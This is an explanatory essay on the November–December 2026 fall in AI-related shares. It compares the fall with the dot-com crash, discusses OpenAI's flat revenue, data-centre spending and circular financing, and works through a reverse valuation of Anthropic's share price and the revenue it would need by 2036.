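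On Friday 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, its seventh daily loss in a row, and the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.3%, which wiped out its gain for the year. Nvidia lost 14%, its rival AMD 13.3% and the memory maker Micron 13.9%. Anthropic fell 8.5% to $88.91. Some companies outside technology rose, including the food maker General Mills and the housebuilder Lennar.

Prices then partly recovered until Friday 4 December, when the S&P 500 lost 1.5% and the Nasdaq 2.4%. Nvidia fell 7.8%, and Oracle, which rents out data centres, dropped to its lowest price in more than three years. The Nasdaq still ended that day about 4% above its level at the end of 2025. An E\*TRADE strategist quoted by Inquisitr counted 15 falls of this size from record highs since 1983, five of which deepened to 20% or more.

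### The comparison with 2000

In *Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (22 November 2026), Wall Street Journal columnist James Mackintosh compared seven technology companies that were already listed in 2000. The table shows how far each had fallen from its high by the end of 2000, and from its 2026 high by the time he wrote.

| | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | −60% | −64% |
| Oracle | −37% | −60% |
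| Cisco | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | −54% | −42% |
| Seagate | −37% | −60% |
| Nvidia | −62% | −48% |

The average fall was 52% in 2000 and 51% in 2026. The S&P 500 also fell by similar amounts, almost 15% and 12%, because investors moved into safer companies both times. Shares in utilities and makers of household goods rose more than 40% in 2000, and healthcare shares rose 24% between late April and late November 2026.

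The resemblance is weaker than these figures suggest. All seven companies sell equipment or computing services and survived the dot-com crash, so the list leaves out the internet companies that lost the most. By the end of 2000 the Nasdaq Composite had lost about half its value, while in 2026 the Nasdaq 100 had only just reached a 20% fall, and only briefly. Shares had also been far more expensive relative to profits in 2000. Nvidia's value of about $3.6 trillion on 19 November implies a high of about $6 trillion, some 50 times its profit in the year to January 2026. Cisco was valued at nearly 190 times its profit in March 2000.

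Mackintosh points to the recession that followed the dot-com crash and caused another deep fall in 2001. Nobody knew in early December 2026 whether a recession would follow this time. American employment shrank by 6,000 in November, but unemployment also fell, to 4%.

Internet use kept growing while the Nasdaq fell after 2000. An exact repeat of that fall in AI shares would be terrible for shareholders but would provide very little evidence about how many people will use AI.

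### A famous proof on a bad day for shares

On 20 November, the worst day of the sell-off, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had reported that its newest model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index.

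Anthropic's shares fell on the day its AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Investors who paid $97 for a share on Thursday already expected Claude to improve a great deal over the next ten years, so Friday's proof would raise the price only if it made future profits look larger than buyers had expected. Mathematicians are also a small market. Profit depends on what firms will pay for, and GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, did not lead customers to spend more.

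It is also impossible to measure how investors reacted to the proof alone. An event study needs a day on which little else happened, but on 20 November investors were selling technology shares worldwide. The shares might have fallen further without the proof. Computer checks confirmed it on the Saturday, when markets were closed.

The two events show that share prices can be a poor gauge of progress in AI. Someone who followed only the Nasdaq would have wrongly concluded that the technology had suffered a setback, both in January 2025, when DeepSeek's cheap model sent Nvidia's shares down, and in November 2026. In both cases investors were revising their forecasts of who would earn money from AI, and when.

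Investors and journalists hardly mentioned slower AI progress when they explained the fall at the time, though it could have contributed if investors had expected even more than they got. Richard Saperstein of the investment firm Treasury Partners blamed slower construction of data centres, less money for AI projects and slower growth of technology profits. All of these affect share prices at a later stage than AI capability does.

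### Fewer new data centres

Investors worried on 20 November that companies would build fewer data centres and that the government would restrict chip exports further. If they were right, there would be less computing power, which would limit how much people can use AI. Chip makers would suffer first, because their sales depend on how fast their customers expand.

If a cloud company owns 100 units of equipment and a quarter of it wears out each year, it has to buy 125 units to have 200 next year, but only 75 to have 150. Lowering its target by 25% therefore cuts its purchases by 40%. A modest change in expected AI use, or in permission to build, can halve the growth that investors in Nvidia had paid for.

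Slower construction of data centres fits the pattern of losses on 20 November better than a general loss of faith in AI does. Shares in the three chip makers fell by 13–14%, and Anthropic's fell by 8.5%. Slower construction also benefits companies that already own data centres, because they can charge more when computing power is scarce. Owners of fibre in 2001, by contrast, had too much capacity, which pushed prices down.

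### OpenAI's flat revenue

OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. This was almost 20% below its internal target for the quarter, which implies a target of about $62 billion. Revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). The company lost $13.5 billion from operations in its latest quarter and was having trouble raising another $20 billion from investors.

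OpenAI calculates these figures by adding its income from current subscriptions to a projection of a year's pay-as-you-go use, based on recent use. They are not audited sales, and the method exaggerates growth when use is rising, so a flat figure is bad news.

OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn isn't evidence that spending on AI had stopped growing. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $71 billion at the end of September to about $81 billion at the end of October. If OpenAI's stayed at $50 billion, the two companies' combined rate grew 8% in one month, from $121 billion to $131 billion. Customers seem to have moved back and forth between them. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, partly attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter to OpenAI's gains in market share. OpenAI's flat autumn mainly reflects its share of the market, which is a separate step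 in the valuation chain from the size of the market.

OpenAI's revenue mattered a great deal to some suppliers. Oracle signed a contract in 2025 to provide OpenAI with computing power worth a reported $300 billion, and it has borrowed heavily to build the data centres. If OpenAI can't pay, Oracle will be left with equipment that loses its value quickly. Oracle's shares had fallen more than Nvidia's even before the news about OpenAI's revenue.

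### Borrowing, interest rates and Nvidia's accounts

The Bank of England warned in late November that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

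Anthropic's listing is an example of circular financing, in which suppliers invest in their own customers. Seven companies bought $26 billion of its shares alongside the public sale, according to Bercea's *Anthropic IPO*. Google and Nvidia took about $10 billion each, and Microsoft also bought shares. Anthropic has in turn promised to buy at least $121 billion of computing power from Google and $47 billion from Microsoft. Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, is due at least $110 billion. If Anthropic's sales fall short, these suppliers lose orders while their investments lose value. Lenders who understand this will charge all of these companies more, or lend less.

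Rising interest rates are a poor explanation for the big daily falls. The 30-year government bond yield hit its September high six days before the S&P 500 set its record. On 20 November the ten-year yield fell from 5.04% to 4.93%, and on 4 December it fell again. Lower yields should raise share prices, so on those days the selling of shares was probably pushing yields down.

Higher rates may have done more harm over the whole autumn. Under the assumptions used earlier for cloud companies, a lasting rise in the required return from 8% to 9% cuts a young company's value by 27% and a mature company's by 20%. Higher rates can therefore explain some of the fall in young AI companies' shares, but they can't easily explain why healthcare shares rose while Nvidia's halved.

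Nvidia's fall on 4 December followed a report by the news site Semafor that the company would miss that day's deadline for its quarterly accounts. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reports that senators had questioned Huang on 3 December about the suspected diversion of Nvidia's chips. Late accounts make investors less sure of current revenue and profit, on which every forecast is based, but they give no new information about demand for chips. AMD, Broadcom and the data-centre company CoreWeave, whose accounts were not late, also fell sharply that day, so the worries about OpenAI probably account for part of Nvidia's fall. On 20 November Nvidia had fallen hardly any further than AMD or Micron, which suggests that the scandal added little to its fall that day.

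### The revenue that Anthropic's price required

Anthropic is the first large company in the boom whose share price depends almost entirely on selling AI models, so a reverse valuation of it is closer to a forecast about AI than the same exercise for Amazon or Microsoft. The result depends heavily on which shares one counts. Bercea puts the number in issue after the listing at 13.22 billion. Adding options, stock promised to staff and other commitments gives 18.14 billion. At the first day's closing price, Anthropic was worth $1.28 trillion on the smaller count and $1.76 trillion on the larger. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, used the smaller count, and ABC News used the larger.

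The usual assumptions are a 10% return, no payouts for ten years, and then a price of 20 times earnings. With these and the smaller count, Anthropic must be worth $3.33 trillion in 2036, which requires a yearly profit of about $167 billion. At a 25% margin, it would need about $670 billion of revenue, slightly more than Amazon's total sales in 2024. The table shows the revenue needed in 2036 under other assumptions.

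| Return required per year | Issued shares, 25% margin | Same, with a multiple that fits the return | All promised shares, 25% margin | All promised shares, 15% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $550 billion | $280 billion | $760 billion | $1,270 billion |
| 10% | $670 billion | $670 billion | $910 billion | $1,520 billion |
| 12% | $800 billion | $1,200 billion | $1,090 billion | $1,820 billion |

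The second column of figures uses the final multiples worked out earlier, 40 for an 8% return and 13 for a 12% return. The larger share count is the better guide, because holders of options and promised stock will share in the profits. It overstates the total slightly, since option holders must pay for their shares.

Anthropic's cash has the opposite effect. It had about $132 billion at the end of June and raised about $105 billion more in November. Subtracting spare cash from the price would reduce the $670 billion to about $540 billion, but the cash is hardly spare, because Anthropic has committed to spending about $901 billion on computing, or about 23 years of computing costs at the third-quarter rate.

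### Anthropic's sales and costs so far

Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, of which $17 billion came in the third quarter. The prospectus also gives a yearly revenue rate of $81 billion at the end of October.

To reach $670 billion in 2036, revenue would have to grow 34% a year from the past four quarters' total of about $35 billion. From the October rate, it would have to grow 23% a year, or 27% on the larger share count. In Ofek and Richardson's comparison data, at most 2% of the largest companies had raised their profit that fast for ten years.

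But if revenue reaches $160 billion in 2027, growth of about 17% a year is enough after that. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, also found that the outcome depends heavily on next year's revenue, using a price of $2 trillion. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion and later growth matches Alphabet's best decade, a buyer earns 2–5% a year, no better than a government bond. If next year's revenue is $193 billion, the buyer earns 11–14%. Both revenue figures came from Anthropic's recent growth, measured in different ways.

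Anthropic's latest quarterly results are inconclusive. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that revenue grew by about 45% in three months, after more than doubling in the previous three. Damodaran attributes the slowdown to a shortage of computing power, customers' moves to cheaper open models, and OpenAI's gains. The shortage is the least worrying of the three because it means that customers wanted more than Anthropic could sell them.

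The 25% margin is the more doubtful assumption. It is after tax, so Anthropic would need a margin of about 32% before tax. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million, or 3% of revenue. Sacra puts the margin at 15% excluding donations and share awards to staff, but share awards are a real cost to shareholders. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing, up from 48% in the second quarter, because it had bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at high prices.

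*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, the most alarming figure in the prospectus but the least important. Nearly all of the loss came from notes that convert into Anthropic's shares. The notes rose in value with the company, and accounting rules treat that rise as a loss. The operating loss was $693 million.

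### Other estimates of Anthropic's value

Damodaran valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion in October, before the listing, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site. He forecast revenue of close to $1 trillion in 2036, ranging from $200 billion in his worst case to $1.5 trillion in his best. He also forecast an operating margin of about 27%, which is about 21% after tax. At that after-tax margin, justifying the first day's closing price on the larger share count required revenue of about $1.07 trillion. Investors on 19 November were therefore slightly more optimistic than Damodaran and paid about 19% more than his estimate.

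Other analysts disagreed by a factor of ten. Dina (2026), in *'Most ridiculous IPO of 2026'*, reports that the research firm New Constructs thought Anthropic might be worth only $144 billion, and calculated that the company would need twice Nvidia's profits by 2035 to justify a price of $2 trillion. PitchBook (2026), a data company, calculated that Anthropic would need $345–450 billion of revenue as early as 2030 to justify the $965 billion at which private investors had valued it in May. That valuation would drop by 70–81% if Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, fell below 35%. PitchBook estimated the margin at 44% in the second quarter.

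Phalippou (2026) objects to such valuations in *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*. He argues that the arithmetic can be flawless, but the inputs matter far more, and nobody can know them for a company whose main product is only a few years old. This is a fair criticism of anyone who offers a single figure for Anthropic's value. A reverse valuation has a smaller aim, but it has the same weakness when somebody quotes only one row of the table, because the answers range from $280 billion to $1.8 trillion.

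Investors set this price when Anthropic had offered only about 7% of its shares to the public, not much more than the 5% of Palm that 3Com sold in 2000. Insiders can sell up to 1.3 billion more shares, more than Anthropic offered in November, on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and up to 1.7 billion after the annual results. The dates are public, so investors should already have allowed for them in the price. But internet shares fell as such dates approached in 1999 and 2000.

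### From Anthropic's revenue to AI use

An investor who wants to use Anthropic's revenue to forecast how widely people will use AI has to estimate the whole industry's revenue. If Anthropic has a third of the market in 2036, revenue of $670 billion implies that customers spend about $2 trillion a year on AI models. If it has two-thirds, they spend about $1 trillion. Anthropic's share price is the same in both cases, so investors can't use it to tell which is right.

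Anthropic encouraged investors to think of a huge market. According to Fortune (2026), it estimated that it could in theory compete for $30 trillion of revenue a year, about as much as the whole output of the United States. Revenue of $670 billion looks easy to reach because it is only 2.2% of that figure. Kay invented the company C.com, with its modest 5% of an impossible market, to mock this kind of argument.

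Spending is also a loose guide to the number of users. A billion people paying $670 a year each would produce the required revenue, and so would 20 million programmers whose agents cost $33,500 a year each. Anthropic is now closer to the second case, with five customers providing a quarter of its revenue and 1,900 firms spending more than $1 million a year on Claude. If the price per task falls by 90% and people run ten times as many tasks, revenue stays the same. Free and open models add to use without adding to sales.

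When Anthropic's shares fell to $88.91 on 20 November, the 2036 revenue needed to justify their price dropped from about $670 billion to $610 billion. Switching from one share count to the other changes the figure much more, and the uncertainty about margins is far larger still. Even if the whole fall reflected a new forecast of AI spending, and none of it came from frightened sellers or early buyers taking a profit, investors would have lowered that forecast by less than a tenth.
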